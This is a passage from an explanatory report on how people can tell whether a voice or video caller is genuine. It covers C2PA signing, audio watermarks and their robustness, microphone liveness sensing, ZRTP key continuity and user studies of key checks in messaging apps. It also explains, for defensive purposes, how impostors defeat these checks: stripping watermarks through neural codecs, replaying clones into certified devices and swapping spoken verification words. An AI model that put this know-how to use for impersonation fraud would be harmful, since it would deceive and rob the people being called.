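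IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, points out that software that reads these records does not test whether the content is true or AI-generated. The records are also easy to lose. LinkedIn, for example, puts an icon on images that have credentials but strips the record from the copy it displays. A publisher can keep a copy of the record in an online registry and find it through a watermark. But recordings still lack credentials so often that their absence proves almost nothing.

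### Which phones and cameras sign

In July 2026, IPTC listed Google's Pixel phones and certain Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony cameras among the products that support C2PA. Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds records to images when someone edits them with AI. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach records to the content their AI systems generate, and TikTok reads these records to label AI videos. C2PA (2026) counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications.

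Apple designed its own signing method for the iPhone 18 Pro, announced in September 2026. In an optional camera mode called Reference Image, the image sensor itself signs what it captures (Apple, 2026).

Most of this technology is for still photographs. Apple's mode covers only photos from the main camera. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* for individual photographers did not support video as of December 2026, although Sony makes a camcorder that supports C2PA. France Télévisions signs its daily news programme, but it signs the finished video file.

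### What changes in a live call

A voice message suits the standard because it is also a finished file. But during a call, Anna's phone sends her speech while she is still talking, in compressed packets of perhaps 20 milliseconds, and some may never arrive. A telephone network may also recompress the speech in another format, which changes the hash even if Ben hears no difference. Each company that converts the sound could sign its own conversion, as an editing app does, but Ben's phone would then have to trust every company along the route.

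Version 2.3 of the standard, from December 2025, solves part of the problem for live video. Broadcasting software divides the stream into segments and signs each one. It can put a full record in every segment, or save data by using temporary keys. In that case, a signed record at the start of the stream supplies the public halves of the keys, and each segment carries a short signed message with its hash and position in the sequence. A viewer's player can then detect altered or moved segments. Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026) reports that the temporary-key method added 0.56% to the data, compared with about 5% in earlier work that put a full record in each segment.

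Segments last a few seconds in the demonstration Haller describes. Ben's phone cannot check a two-second segment until all of it has arrived, and a two-second pause before every reply would ruin a conversation. The phone could instead play the sound at once and warn Ben two seconds later if the check fails, which would still be soon enough to stop a bank transfer. Shorter segments would reduce the delay but add more data. A typical signature takes 64 bytes, so signing every 20-millisecond packet would add about 26 kilobits a second, roughly as much as the compressed speech. Signing every half second would add only about 1 kilobit a second.

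The obstacle to signed calls is therefore file format rather than delay. The standard's live method covers only streams in a particular family of file formats, which WebRTC, the technology that carries calls in web browsers and many apps, does not use. IBC's *Open Source C2PA live-streaming ingestion with WebRTC using Digitally Signed Content* (2026) announced a demonstration that places the signatures inside the compressed video. This method would need an equivalent for sound before it could help with voice calls. In July 2026, IPTC knew of successful trials of C2PA live streaming but no system in regular use. Zoom, Teams and Meet do not appear to use C2PA for calls.

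Calling apps also need C2PA less than broadcasters do. An encrypted call already protects each packet with a check value based on the callers' shared secret, so an outsider cannot alter the sound unnoticed. C2PA could add a statement about what kind of device produced the sound, but Ben would still need to know whose device it was.

### Watermarks in synthetic speech

A watermark is a signal hidden in audio or video that software can read and people do not notice. Unlike a C2PA record, it is part of the sound, so it stays when an app strips the data attached to a file. If the makers of speech generators add a watermark to everything their software produces, Ben's phone can check for it.

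*MelShield* (2026) adds its mark before the sound wave exists. Many generators first produce a spectrogram, a grid of numbers for the loudness of each frequency at each moment, and then turn the grid into sound. *MelShield* uses a secret key to create patterns of +1 and −1 across part of the grid, one for each bit of a user's ID. In a simplified example, four cells hold 50, 52, 47 and 51, and the pattern is +1, −1, +1, −1. To write a 1, the software adds the pattern and gets 51, 51, 48 and 50. To write a 0, it subtracts the pattern. A detector with the original grid subtracts it from the marked one, multiplies each difference by the matching number in the pattern and adds up the results, which gives 4 for a 1 and −4 for a 0. Noise on the line also shifts the cells, but those shifts are unrelated to the pattern, so they mostly cancel out over thousands of cells.

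The reader needs the original grid, so this method could help a company trace a fraudulent clip to a customer afterwards but could not help Ben's phone during the call. Meta's AudioSeal needs only the marked sound. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) explains that AudioSeal's developers trained two neural networks together, a generator that adds a faint signal to the speech and a detector that finds it. A penalty during training encouraged the generator to hide the signal where louder sounds mask it. The detector judges each moment separately, so it could in principle find a few cloned words in a genuine conversation.

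SynthID, Google's watermark for images and audio, has a secret design. IPTC reports that Google's Gemini model adds SynthID to generated images alongside a C2PA record, and that OpenAI has announced plans to adopt the watermark. AudioSeal's code is public, so outside researchers can test it more easily, and more is known about how its marks survive.

Keeping a watermark's design secret makes the watermark harder to remove but also harder to check. IPTC considers secrecy unavoidable because people can easily reverse-engineer a published design. Software that uses a watermark to find a lost C2PA record may have to query every registered watermarking company. On a live call, a phone that worked this way would send a private conversation to all of them.

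### Whether the mark reaches the other phone

The AudioSeal watermark survives ordinary music compression more reliably than neural codecs. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), its detector found the mark in 100% of clips after MP3 and AAC compression, with no false alarms. Detection fell to between 55% and 91% after three settings of the neural codec DAC, and to zero after another, TiCodec. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) also found that AudioSeal withstood DAC but failed badly with four other codecs.

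Better designs may help. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) tested watermarks on speech from Moshi, a conversational AI model. A single pass through the neural codec Mimi removed nearly all the watermarks added to finished speech. The paper's own watermark, built around the codec, was still detectable in 80.7% of cases after eight passes. If neural codecs spread to ordinary calls, as King expects, the older watermarks will fail there. An impostor can already cause the same failure by running a clone through a neural codec before playing it.

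None of these tests used the codecs of today's phone calls. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) tested such codecs, but with a different watermark. Its detector found 98% of marks after G.711, the traditional landline codec, and most of them after Opus at 96 kilobits a second. With Opus at 48 kilobits, it found only 8% of marks but reported one in half of the unmarked clips. Internet voice calls often run at even lower rates. AudioSeal might do better, as it does with MP3, but its MP3 results don't show how well it would work on calls.

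Even a watermark that survives every codec is present only if the impostor's software adds it. Some speech generators that anyone can download add no mark, and anyone running an open-source generator on their own computer can delete the step that adds one. The absence of a watermark therefore does not show that a voice is human. Widespread marking by commercial services would still be useful, because those services are the easiest for fraudsters to rent.

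A watermark reader could also avoid the many false alarms that make ordinary detectors hard to use. Suppose a tenth of clones carried a readable mark and the reader wrongly found a mark in one of every million genuine calls. Among a million calls that included 100 clones, it would raise about ten correct alarms and one false one, but it would miss the other 90 clones.

### Marking human speech at the microphone

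The opposite approach is to mark genuine speech and leave synthetic speech unmarked. Impostors then gain nothing by choosing software that adds no watermark, because their synthetic speech would need a mark reserved for genuine speech.

OriginStory, a winner of the US Federal Trade Commission's Voice Cloning Challenge in 2024, records a person's speech while measuring signals from their throat and mouth, according to the FTC's *The Challenge*. If the two match, the device adds a watermark or signature to the audio as evidence that a human produced it. Its sensors pick up signals such as breathing, motion and heartbeat, according to Michigan Public's *The government announced winners of a contest* (2024). Visar Berisha, a professor at Arizona State University, developed OriginStory with Daniel Bliss, Julie Liss and Drena Kusari.

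It is unclear what hardware OriginStory would need. The FTC describes sensors that many devices already contain, but ASU News' *Don't believe what you hear* (2024) calls OriginStory a new type of microphone. A phone on a table during a speakerphone call is also badly placed to sense anyone's throat, so the technology seems better suited to headsets and earphones.

Adoption is a bigger obstacle. As long as most people have ordinary microphones, an unmarked voice nearly always belongs to an honest caller, and Ben would be wrong to hang up on it. A missing mark becomes informative only when almost everyone he knows has the technology, and even then people can easily overlook it. A person who has lost their voice and speaks through a synthetic copy could never get the mark.

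### Playing a clone into a genuine device

An impostor can get a valid signature without breaking any cryptography by playing Anna's cloned voice from a loudspeaker into a genuine phone. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised a similar objection to Apple's design, that someone could use the camera to photograph a screen.

Camera makers can answer with depth. Sony offers a check that the subject was a real three-dimensional object and not a flat screen. C2PA's standard has a place for depth data as well, and requires the camera to measure it optically, since AI can guess depth from a flat picture. Apple analyses the raw sensor data for signs of fraud, but its technical description does not specify whether this includes looking for photographed screens, according to Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend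 Against AI Manipulation?*

Depth does not help with sound, so a microphone needs other evidence of a living speaker. OriginStory's sensors are meant to provide it by detecting activity in the throat, which a loudspeaker lacks. *Beyond the Voice* (2025) pursues a similar idea with motion sensors that track the speaker's mouth. These checks should stop an impostor who types words and plays them in a cloned voice. It is harder to stop one who speaks the words himself while software converts his voice, because his mouth and throat make nearly the right movements. The sensors then have to detect the conversion delay or a mismatch in pitch, so they would miss a skilled mimic who needs no software.

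A more technical impostor would feed the clone directly to the signing software instead of playing it through a loudspeaker. Phone makers try to prevent this with attested hardware, in which a protected chip confirms that the phone is running approved, unmodified software. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that this protection can fail. Buchanan produced an AI-generated image that C2PA's checks accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel camera app, which held the highest security rating in C2PA's certification programme. He argues that weaknesses in the hardware of existing phones make a full repair unrealistic.

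Apple's design tries to close this gap by having the sensor sign the pixels before they reach the phone's main software. Apple can also revoke fraudulent images later. Because the raw pixels are not yet a viewable picture, Apple's servers check the signature, process the pixels into one, and sign the result.

That arrangement is hard to copy for calls. A phone removes noise and echo from speech and compresses it before sending it, and each of these steps would invalidate a signature made at the microphone. The phone could also send the raw sound, but at 48,000 16-bit samples a second, that would take 768 kilobits a second, more than 20 times as much as a typical compressed call. A server could do the processing, as Apple's do for photos, but it would need access to the conversation. Otherwise the phone has to sign the sound after processing, when tampered software could already have altered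 it.

### The device and the speaker

Even a perfect version of these defences would establish only that a real device recorded a real person, and Ben wants to know which person. IPTC explains that C2PA's core standard covers how someone made a recording and with what tools. Since the certification programme began, only hardware and software products have been able to sign C2PA records. A separate specification, *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person or organisation add their own signature.

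That second signature needs a certificate, and somebody has to check the holder's identity before issuing one. IPTC does this for news publishers, whose certificates cost from hundreds to a few thousand dollars a year. A broadcaster can justify that price, but a family is unlikely to pay it. Even if Ben saw a certificate in Anna's full name, he would still have to work out whether it belonged to his daughter or to someone else with that name.

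Apple deliberately gives all Reference Images the same Apple signature, so that an outsider cannot tell whether two of them came from the same phone. This protects a photographer who documents abuses in a dangerous country. But a father deciding whether to believe a caller would benefit most from being able to link one recording to the next.

Some schemes use audio watermarks to help verify who is calling. *CallShield* (2026), for instance, has the caller prove they hold a key the two parties exchanged beforehand, and uses a watermark to carry that proof.

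### Marks and signatures in the five kinds of call

Whether a call comes from an unknown number or a spoofed one, a watermark helps expose a cloned voice if the impostor used a service that adds one and the mark survives the connection. A missing device signature would mean little, since hardly any calls carry one. The recipient's phone might confirm that a certified device captured the voice, but this wouldn't identify the caller, because an impostor can buy a certified device too.

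If a thief has taken over Anna's account by stealing her phone, the signature would come from the right device. A watermark could still reveal that the voice is cloned, and a microphone like OriginStory's might not mark it as human.

Signing is most useful in video meetings. A company could give its employees cameras that sign their video, and reject any video without a signature. This would stop an impostor from feeding prepared footage straight into the meeting software. The impostor could still point a certified camera at a screen, so the cameras would also need a depth check. Such a rule is practical for an employer because it controls the equipment at both ends, but Ben cannot refuse calls from everyone with an older phone.

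If Anna's microphone marked her speech as human, the mark would remain when Mallory relayed her voice in a man-in-the-middle attack. If Anna's phone signed each segment of audio, Mallory could not change an account number and keep the phone's signature. But she could play the whole conversation, including the new digits in Anna's cloned voice, into a certified phone of her own and pass on that phone's signatures instead. Ben's software would accept them unless it already knew which phone was Anna's.

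## Recognising a caller by an unchanged key

Ben's phone can recognise Anna's phone by storing her public key once and comparing it with the key it receives on every later call. Engineers call this key continuity. No company has to issue a certificate, and the comparison works the same way whether Anna has a cold, speaks through a synthetic voice or says nothing.

### Trust on first use

The method became common through Secure Shell (SSH), which system administrators use to log in to distant computers over an encrypted connection. A computer posing as the right one could collect their passwords, so each server has a key pair to prove its identity. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) describes two ways for an administrator's computer to learn which public key belongs to which server. A central authority can certify every key, or the administrator's computer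 can keep its own list of servers and keys.

The easiest way to fill that list, called trust on first use, is to accept and save whatever key a server presents on the first connection, then compare it with the key presented on every later one. A cautious user can also check the first key by comparing its fingerprint, a short code computed from the key, with the one the server's administrator reads out. Ylonen and Lonvick suggested doing this by telephone. Red Hat's *Event Sequence of an SSH Connection* explains that if a later key differs from the saved one, the user has to delete the saved key before connecting again.

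The protection depends on the first contact. If the first key was genuine and its private half has stayed secret, every later connection that passes the comparison reaches a machine holding that private key. An attacker who arrives later has a different key and triggers a warning. But an attacker who intercepts the first connection gets her own key saved under the server's name. She then has to intercept every later connection too, because the genuine key will trigger a warning the first time she misses one. The user could easily take that warning to mean that this connection, the first honest one, is under attack.

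Ylonen and Lonvick recommended against accepting a key unchecked, but they allowed it because no widespread system for certifying keys existed and because the older programs people would otherwise have kept using, such as telnet, were much less secure. Developers then applied the idea outside SSH, and Gutmann (2008) drafted advice for them in *Key Management through Key Continuity (KCM)*.

### A key exchange that callers can check aloud

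The ZRTP protocol applies key continuity to voice calls. In *ZRTP*, Zimmermann, Johnston and Callas (2011) wanted to avoid central certification, which they considered painful and often futile to set up. They compare their approach to SSH and use Gutmann's name for it, the "baby duck" model, which presumably refers to the way a duckling follows the first creature it sees.

Callers can do something that an SSH server cannot, which is talk to each other. After the phones have agreed on a secret, both screens show a short authentication string, a few characters or words that the callers read aloud and compare. Suppose Anna's phone starts the exchange:

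1. The phones send each other random ID numbers, which they use to look up any secret stored from earlier calls.
2. Anna's phone picks a new private number and computes a public number from it, as it computed 8 from 6 in the earlier example. It sends only a hash of the public number.
3. Ben's phone sends its own public number, 19 in the example.
4. Anna's phone sends the 8. Ben's phone hashes it and stops the exchange if the result differs from the hash in step 2.
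5. Both phones compute the shared secret, then derive the encryption keys and the string from it.

A 16-bit string has 65,536 possible values. The phones can show it as two words, each from a list of 256, such as "dashboard liberty". If Mallory is intercepting the call, the two phones hold different secrets and will almost certainly show different words.

### Why the attacker gets only one guess

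Mallory needs both screens to show the same words. Without the hash in step 2, she could collect the public numbers from both phones and then search for numbers of her own that produce a match. She might try 256 candidates on Anna's side and 256 on Ben's. That makes 65,536 pairs, each with a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching, so she would find a match about 63% of the time. With 1,000 candidates on each side, she would almost certainly succeed, and a computer could finish the search quickly.

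The hash commits Anna's phone to its number, because changing the number afterwards would fail the check in step 4. The hash also prevents Mallory's search, because Anna's phone reveals its number only after Mallory has sent hers, and Ben's phone reveals its number only after Mallory has committed to one.

Mallory can complete one exchange first and see that it gives "dashboard liberty". In the other exchange, she has to fix her number before she sees the genuine one, so she can't control which words result. The chance that they match is 1 in 65,536, or about 0.0015%. She can try again on another call, but each failure leaves different words on the two callers' screens, which they can notice.

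Without the commitment, the string would have to be much longer. It would need about 80 bits, or ten words, to withstand a search of a trillion candidates on each side, and few people would read ten words aloud at the start of a call.

### Secrets kept from one call to the next

Anna and Ben do not have to read the words every time. At the end of each exchange, both phones derive a new secret from that call's keys and store it. On the next call, the phones swap hashes of their stored secrets to check that they match, then mix the stored secret into the new encryption keys.

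Suppose Anna and Ben compare the words in January and Mallory gets onto their line in February. She can still run a separate key exchange with each phone, but she lacks the secret from January. If she makes up the hashes, the phones detect a mismatch and warn their owners to compare the words. If she passes on the genuine hashes, the phones mix that secret into the keys, so she cannot compute them and the call fails.

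A successful comparison also verifies earlier calls. If Anna and Ben first read the words on their tenth call and the words match, nobody was between them on the previous nine, provided that the chain of stored secrets is unbroken. If Mallory had been between them from the start, each phone would share its secret with her instead of the other phone. She would have to intercept every call, because the first one she missed would expose the mismatch.

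Continual replacement makes theft less damaging than it is with SSH. Someone who steals an SSH private key can use it until its owner replaces it. Someone who copies ZRTP's stored secrets has to intercept the very next call, because after that the phones have new ones. But restoring a phone from a backup can bring back an old secret and cause a false alarm, which the phone repeats on every call until the callers confirm that the words match. Work on ZRTP continues. *PostQuantum algorithms in ZRTP Media Path Key Agreement for Unicast Secure RTP* (Zimmermann, Pascal and Ferreira, 2024), a draft, adds algorithms meant to resist quantum computers.

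An attacker impersonating Anna can avoid the mismatch warning by sending a new ID number. Ben's phone looks up the stored secret under the ID that the other device sends. If the ID is new, the phone finds no secret, treats the call as a first contact and gives no warning. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend displaying a contact's name when the ID and the secret match and the callers have confirmed the words before. The only sign of the attack would then be that Anna's name is missing.

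### Imitating the voice that reads the words

Reading the words aloud exposes Mallory only if she cannot replace what the callers say. Brad Ideas' *Zphone and the "rich little attack"*, a blog post about a conversation with Zimmermann, names the problem after Rich Little, a comedian famous for his impressions. Zimmermann and colleagues replied in 2011 that Mallory must do more than imitate a voice. She does not know when the callers will bring up the words, which of them will speak or how they will phrase it. She has to substitute her version at the right moment, and on a video call the lip movements have to match. Even strangers could notice if the voice reading the words differed from the voice in the rest of the conversation.

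Shirvanian and Saxena (2014), in *Wiretapping via Mimicry*, tested how well people could detect such substitutions. One program made forgeries by cutting up recordings of the target reading other strings and rearranging the pieces. Another converted an attacker's voice into the target's after training on 50 sentences, less than three minutes of speech.

Thirty people, mostly young and well educated, took part in an online survey. They listened to three sentences from a speaker, then heard other clips and answered whether the same person was speaking. They did not know that the study was about security. The researchers counted half of the "maybe" answers as "yes", which gave these acceptance rates:

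| What the speaker read | Genuine speaker | Different speaker | Converted voice | Rearranged recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 57.5% | 14.5% | 61.3% | 87.5% |
| Words from the PGP list | 51.7% | 17.7% | 50.0% | 68.8% |
| Short sentence | 50.8% | 21.7% | 51.4% | 81.7% |
| All types | 55.4% | 18.0% | 50.6% | 78.2% |

Listeners rejected most clips of a different person but accepted converted voices almost as often as genuine ones. They accepted rearranged recordings more often than genuine clips, probably because the background noise in the genuine clips differed from that in the sentences listeners had just heard. The low acceptance rate for genuine clips shows that listeners can learn little about who is speaking from a second or two of speech.

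The study probably understates how well Ben would do, since he has known Anna's voice for decades, while the participants had heard only three sentences. English was not the first language of 72% of them, and each heard only one or two examples of each forgery. But the voice converter was crude by today's standards. Participants rated its digits 2.3 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.5 for the originals. The newer clones that Barrington and colleagues tested usually passed as the real speaker.

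Shirvanian and Saxena also built software to detect when the string was spoken. It recorded the conversation in three-second pieces, searched each piece for the string and replaced it if necessary. Searching a piece took 1.6 seconds for digits and 4.5 seconds for words from the PGP list. These times exclude the three seconds of recording, so real callers would have noticed a lag. Speech recognition that works while a person is still talking would reduce the lag. Lip movements offered little protection in the one video they tested. Only two participants noticed that the spoken string did not match the speaker's lips.

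Longer strings were harder to imitate closely, but SPIES Lab, Saxena's research group, concludes that both people and machines find short forgeries harder to detect. The short string that the commitment makes possible therefore helps impostors as well as callers. Beyond ZRTP, Alatawi and Saxena (2023) found in *VOICE-ZEUS* that simple voice manipulations could defeat the check that Zoom offers for its encrypted meetings.

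### Checking a key without trusting a voice

*On the Security and Usability of Crypto Phones* (Shirvanian and Saxena, 2015) points out that the spoken check involves two tasks, comparing the strings and recognising the speaker. Closed Captioning Crypto Phones, a system from SPIES Lab, takes over the comparison by transcribing the spoken string and checking it automatically. That prevents careless mistakes, but it does not help with recognising the speaker, because the software can transcribe a clone of Anna's voice as easily as Anna herself.

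Cloning undermines recognition in two situations. If Mallory is in the middle, she can replace the words spoken in each direction, using a voice that matches the rest of the conversation, so comparing the words no longer exposes her. If an impostor calls Ben directly, the two phones share a secret and show the same words, which the impostor reads correctly in the cloned voice. The matching words show that nobody is between the two phones, but Ben was relying on the voice to know whose phone he was connected to.

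Zimmermann and colleagues had already called it "worse than useless" to compare strings with a robot voice at the far end, because an attacker could trivially forge such a voice. Good cloning software extends that objection to human voices, so spoken comparison is no longer good evidence of who is speaking. It is still an obstacle to Mallory, because catching every mention of the words in a live conversation is difficult, especially if Anna brings up dashboards again ten minutes later.

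The safest replacement is to exchange or check keys in person, where Ben can see Anna and one phone can scan a code from the other's screen. *Sounds Good?* (Putz, Haesler and Hollick, 2024) tested a quicker method, an app called PairSonic, with 45 people. People hold their phones close together for a few seconds while the app exchanges their contact details and verifies those details using sound sent between the phones. A group of seven would otherwise need 21 separate checks, one for each pair. Participants preferred PairSonic to an older app in which they had to compare text, although some thought PairSonic was less secure because it took so little effort.

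Relatives who live far apart can send the code through a second channel, such as email, so that an attacker has to tamper with both channels. Shirvanian, Saxena and George (2017), in *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications*, warn that the attacker may control part of the second channel too. The second channel also offers no protection if a thief has the phone that receives both. ZRTP can also mix in a passphrase the callers agreed on beforehand and show whether their passphrases match.

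Retained secrets and stored keys need no new check if the relationship is old enough. If Anna and Ben have called each other for five years without a mismatch, a man in the middle would have had to intercept every call in that time. An ordinary fraudster is very unlikely to have done that, even if Anna and Ben never compared verification words. An unchanged key therefore becomes better evidence the longer the relationship lasts, whereas a familiar voice becomes easier to clone as recordings accumulate.

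### Calls in Signal and WhatsApp

Most people who make encrypted calls use an app that already has keys for their messages. Signal and WhatsApp also use those keys for calls, so callers don't have to read anything aloud. Some such link between the call and the caller is necessary because encryption alone cannot stop a man in the middle, as *Using ZRTP to Secure WebRTC* (Johnston, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2015) points out for WebRTC calls.

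When Anna installs the app, it creates an identity key, a long-term key pair for her account. When she and Ben first make contact, Ben's app downloads the public half from the company's server and saves it, which is an example of trust on first use. The apps then use Anna's and Ben's identity keys to authenticate the exchange that produces their message keys.

When Anna calls, her app sends the set-up data for the call through that encrypted message channel. In WhatsApp, for example, the data include a random secret from which both phones derive the keys for the call. A phone without Anna's keys cannot send valid set-up data in her name, so Ben can be as sure that a call comes from Anna as he is that her messages do. Any mistake that affects the messages, such as a false key that Ben's app accepted at the start, also affects the call.

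Recent evidence indicates that the message channel works as designed. *From Specs to Apps* (Said, Naska and colleagues, 2026) recorded the cryptographic steps of Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web as they ran and found that they matched formal models of the protocol. It then used the models to prove, under stated assumptions about the attacker, that the two sides authenticate each other and that their first shared key stays secret. The work covers messages but not call set-up. The models also reproduced a known weakness, in which a conversation does not become secure again after an attacker has copied its secrets. ZRTP, by contrast, recovers as soon as the attacker fails to intercept a call.

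Two users can compare a 60-digit fingerprint of both their identity keys, which Signal calls a safety number and WhatsApp calls a security code. One comparison, if done correctly, covers messages and calls until either key changes.

Calling apps show users almost nothing about keys during an ordinary call. If Anna calls with her usual key, Ben sees her usual name and picture. If a new account calls, he sees a number, or a name and picture that the caller chose, which could copy Anna's. The app shows no key warning because it has no earlier key for that account. WhatsApp users can silence unknown callers, and Signal asks people to accept a new contact before that contact can ring them.

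When a contact's key changes, usually because they have a new phone, Signal adds a notice to the conversation that the safety number has changed. WhatsApp has a similar notice, but users have to turn it on. Because the notice appears among the messages, someone who answers a call without checking the messages can miss it.

### A call in a daughter's voice

Suppose Ben has had Anna's account in his app for four years, and they once compared safety numbers in person. One evening he gets a call in the app from a number he does not know, and he hears Anna's voice. She says she dropped her phone in a lake, is using a friend's, and needs €900 for a hotel tonight.

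An impostor with a clone of Anna's voice calls Ben from a newly created account. Ben's app looks for a stored key under the unknown number, finds none, and accepts the new one. It does not compare this key with Anna's, because the call did not come from her account, so it shows no warning that her key has changed. The call is properly encrypted, and if Ben asks the caller to read out the safety number, it will match the one on his screen.

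The app would respond differently if the same request reached him another way:

| How the impostor reaches Ben | Key that Ben's phone receives | What Ben sees |
|---|---|---|
| New account with an unknown number | A new key with no earlier one to compare | An unfamiliar number or a self-chosen name, and no key warning |
| Ordinary phone call with a spoofed number | None | Anna's name |
| Anna's account on her stolen, unlocked phone | Anna's usual key | Anna's name and no warning |
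| Anna's account, registered again on the thief's phone | A changed key | Anna's name, and possibly a notice in the conversation |
| Video meeting through a link | Usually none that Ben has stored | Whatever name the guest entered |
| Man in the middle who arrives after a genuine first contact | A changed key | Anna's name, and possibly a notice in the conversation |

The app cannot warn Ben about the call from the unknown number because the caller claims to be Anna only in the conversation. The software just registers a call from someone new. Only Ben knows both that the caller claims to be his daughter and that the call did not come from her account.

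The stored key can still protect Ben if he responds to its absence by hanging up, opening the old conversation and calling Anna there. If she still has her phone and it works, she can answer and expose the fraud. The impostor's story about the lake is meant to prevent this call by explaining why Anna isn't using her usual account and why calling it would be pointless. A kidnapping story does the same and also gives Ben a reason not to hang up, but he could ask someone else in the house to make the call.

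This rule would cause few false alarms. If Anna calls from a strange phone about once a year, Ben has to make about one unnecessary check a year. But if her phone really is in the lake, nobody answers the old account, and his app can't distinguish her from an impostor. Ben then needs something other than a key to check who is calling before he sends the €900.

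## What happens when people are asked to check keys

Key continuity leaves Ben with two jobs. He should compare a code with Anna once, to make sure the stored key is hers. Then, perhaps years later, he has to react sensibly when his phone reports a changed key or when her name is missing from a call. Since 1999, researchers have watched people attempt similar tasks, and most of the results are discouraging. But many of the early failures involved tasks that Ben's phone now does automatically, so the success rates alone don't show how well he would do.

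### Encrypted email

PGP, an email encryption program from 1991, made its users manage their own keys. Before two colleagues could exchange encrypted messages, each had to create a key pair, send the public key to the other and decide whether the key they received was genuine. They also had to pick the right key for each operation, since a sender encrypts with the recipient's public key but signs with their own private key.

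Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, gave PGP 5.0 to 12 people and asked them to send a signed and encrypted message within 90 minutes. Four succeeded, and three accidentally sent the message unencrypted. The program had an attractive graphical interface, but Whitten and Tygar concluded that most computer users could not get effective security from it.

Sixteen years later, *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) tested Mailvelope, which adds PGP to webmail. Ten pairs of people tried to exchange encrypted email, and one pair succeeded within the hour. According to BuzzFeed News, only one of the other nine pairs got as far as exchanging public keys. One participant said of doing this outside the laboratory, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called."

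Simson Garfinkel and Robert Miller had better results in *Johnny 2* (2005), because their software automated most of the steps. It created keys and signed messages, then used colours to show whether each incoming message was signed and whether the signer's key was already known. This was key continuity applied to email. The participants had never used secure email, yet the colours made them significantly less likely to fall for an attacker's messages overall. The attack that still worked well was a message from an address they had never seen before. As with Anna's supposed call from a friend's phone, the software had no earlier key to compare.

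### Finding the check in a messaging app

Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp handle the keys themselves, which removes nearly all the work that PGP users failed at. The only step left to users is optional. They can compare key fingerprints with the other person in case the server supplied a false key.

Schröder, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *When SIGNAL hits the Fan*, tested that step on 28 computer science students in Vienna. Each student chatted on Signal with "Bob", a researcher in another room. Partway through, the researchers started a man-in-the-middle attack that imitated a compromised Signal server. Messages stopped going through, and the app displayed an error about Bob's new key. In the instructions, the researchers asked the students to verify Bob's identity and told them they could call him into the room at any time.

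All 28 students noticed the error. Four accepted the new key without reading the message, and eight never reached the screen with the keys. Those who reached it found two long strings of characters and no instructions. "Ok, those are keys, but what am I gonna do with them?" one asked. Seven students compared the keys correctly.

Thirteen of the other 21 wrongly believed they had verified Bob. Six thought accepting the new key was the verification. Four had met him or asked him questions about himself and the messages he had received. Such questions can expose an impostor but not a man in the middle, because the real Bob answers them. Only three of the seven students who found the mismatch suspected an attack. Signal has since redesigned the screen, so the exact figures are dated.

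People did no better with other apps. Amir Herzberg and Hemi Leibowitz tested 39 people from various backgrounds on WhatsApp, Viber, Telegram and Signal. After a general explanation of the risks, 13% completed the key check, according to *Automatic Detection of Fake Key Attacks in Secure Messaging* (Yadav, Gosain and colleagues, 2022). About three-quarters succeeded after further instruction.

In the study closest to Ben's situation, *Is that you, Alice?*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) put pairs of friends in separate rooms and had one friend obtain a credit card number from the other, using WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger in turn. Twelve pairs were told only to make sure they were talking to their friend and that nobody else could read the messages. They completed the key check in 5 of 36 attempts (14%), and all five came from the same two pairs. Another 24 pairs first read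 six slides explaining that a hacker could intercept their messages and that both friends should see the same key. The slides did not explain where to find the key. These pairs completed the check in 57 of 72 attempts (79%).

The 79% success rate overstates how many checks were secure, because the researchers counted any comparison as a success. In 17 attempts, the friends sent the code through the same text chat they were trying to check, where a man in the middle could have replaced it. Some people read out half the code and decided that was enough. In other pairs, one friend read the whole code while the other just agreed, so an attacker could have passed by saying "yes". Finding and completing the check took 11 minutes on average.

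The pairs without slides had mostly verified each other in their own way. On WhatsApp, 13 participants recognised their friend's voice and ten relied on something only the two of them knew. On Messenger, 12 recognised a face on video. One pair spoke Korean as their check. In 2017 these were reasonable ways to rule out an impostor, though they could not detect a man-in-the-middle attack. Cloning has since made voices and faces weaker evidence, so shared knowledge is now the best of the methods the pairs chose.

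Better design can get many more people to complete the check. Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues, in *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal*, changed the app to prompt people to do the check and lead them through it. In their test, 90% found and completed it, compared with 30% using the existing design. Yet Yadav and colleagues think it's unrealistic to expect people to check every contact, however good the instructions are.

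### Accepting a code that does not match

After people find the codes, they also have to notice when they differ. Shirvanian and colleagues gave 25 people, mostly young and confident with computers, a series of matching and mismatching codes to compare. The participants knew why the task mattered and had nothing else to do. For some comparisons they sat next to the researcher. For others they were in a different room and received the researcher's code by text message or heard it over a call.

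| How participants compared the codes | Wrong codes accepted | Correct codes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Together, Signal scans a QR code | 1.3% | 0% |
| Together, images in Telegram | 2.7% | 0% |
| Together, digits in WhatsApp | 2.7% | 0% |
| Apart, digits read aloud on Viber | 26.5% | 0% |
| Apart, Telegram image sent by text message | 13.0% | 18.9% |
| Apart, WhatsApp digits sent by text message | 39.7% | 22.9% |

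People sitting together could see both screens at once. People in separate rooms had to remember part of the code while switching between two apps on one phone, which several found frustrating.

The averages combine very different kinds of mismatch. When participants compared digits sent by text message, they accepted 60% of codes with a single wrong digit and 52% of those with one wrong block, but only 7% of codes that were wrong throughout. For digits read aloud, the figures were 37%, 29% and 13%. A man in the middle who only substitutes his own keys produces a completely different code, so the most realistic figures for him are the lowest ones, 7% and 13%. He could do better by altering the code on its way to Ben, and if he can replace all of it, even careful comparison won't reveal the attack.

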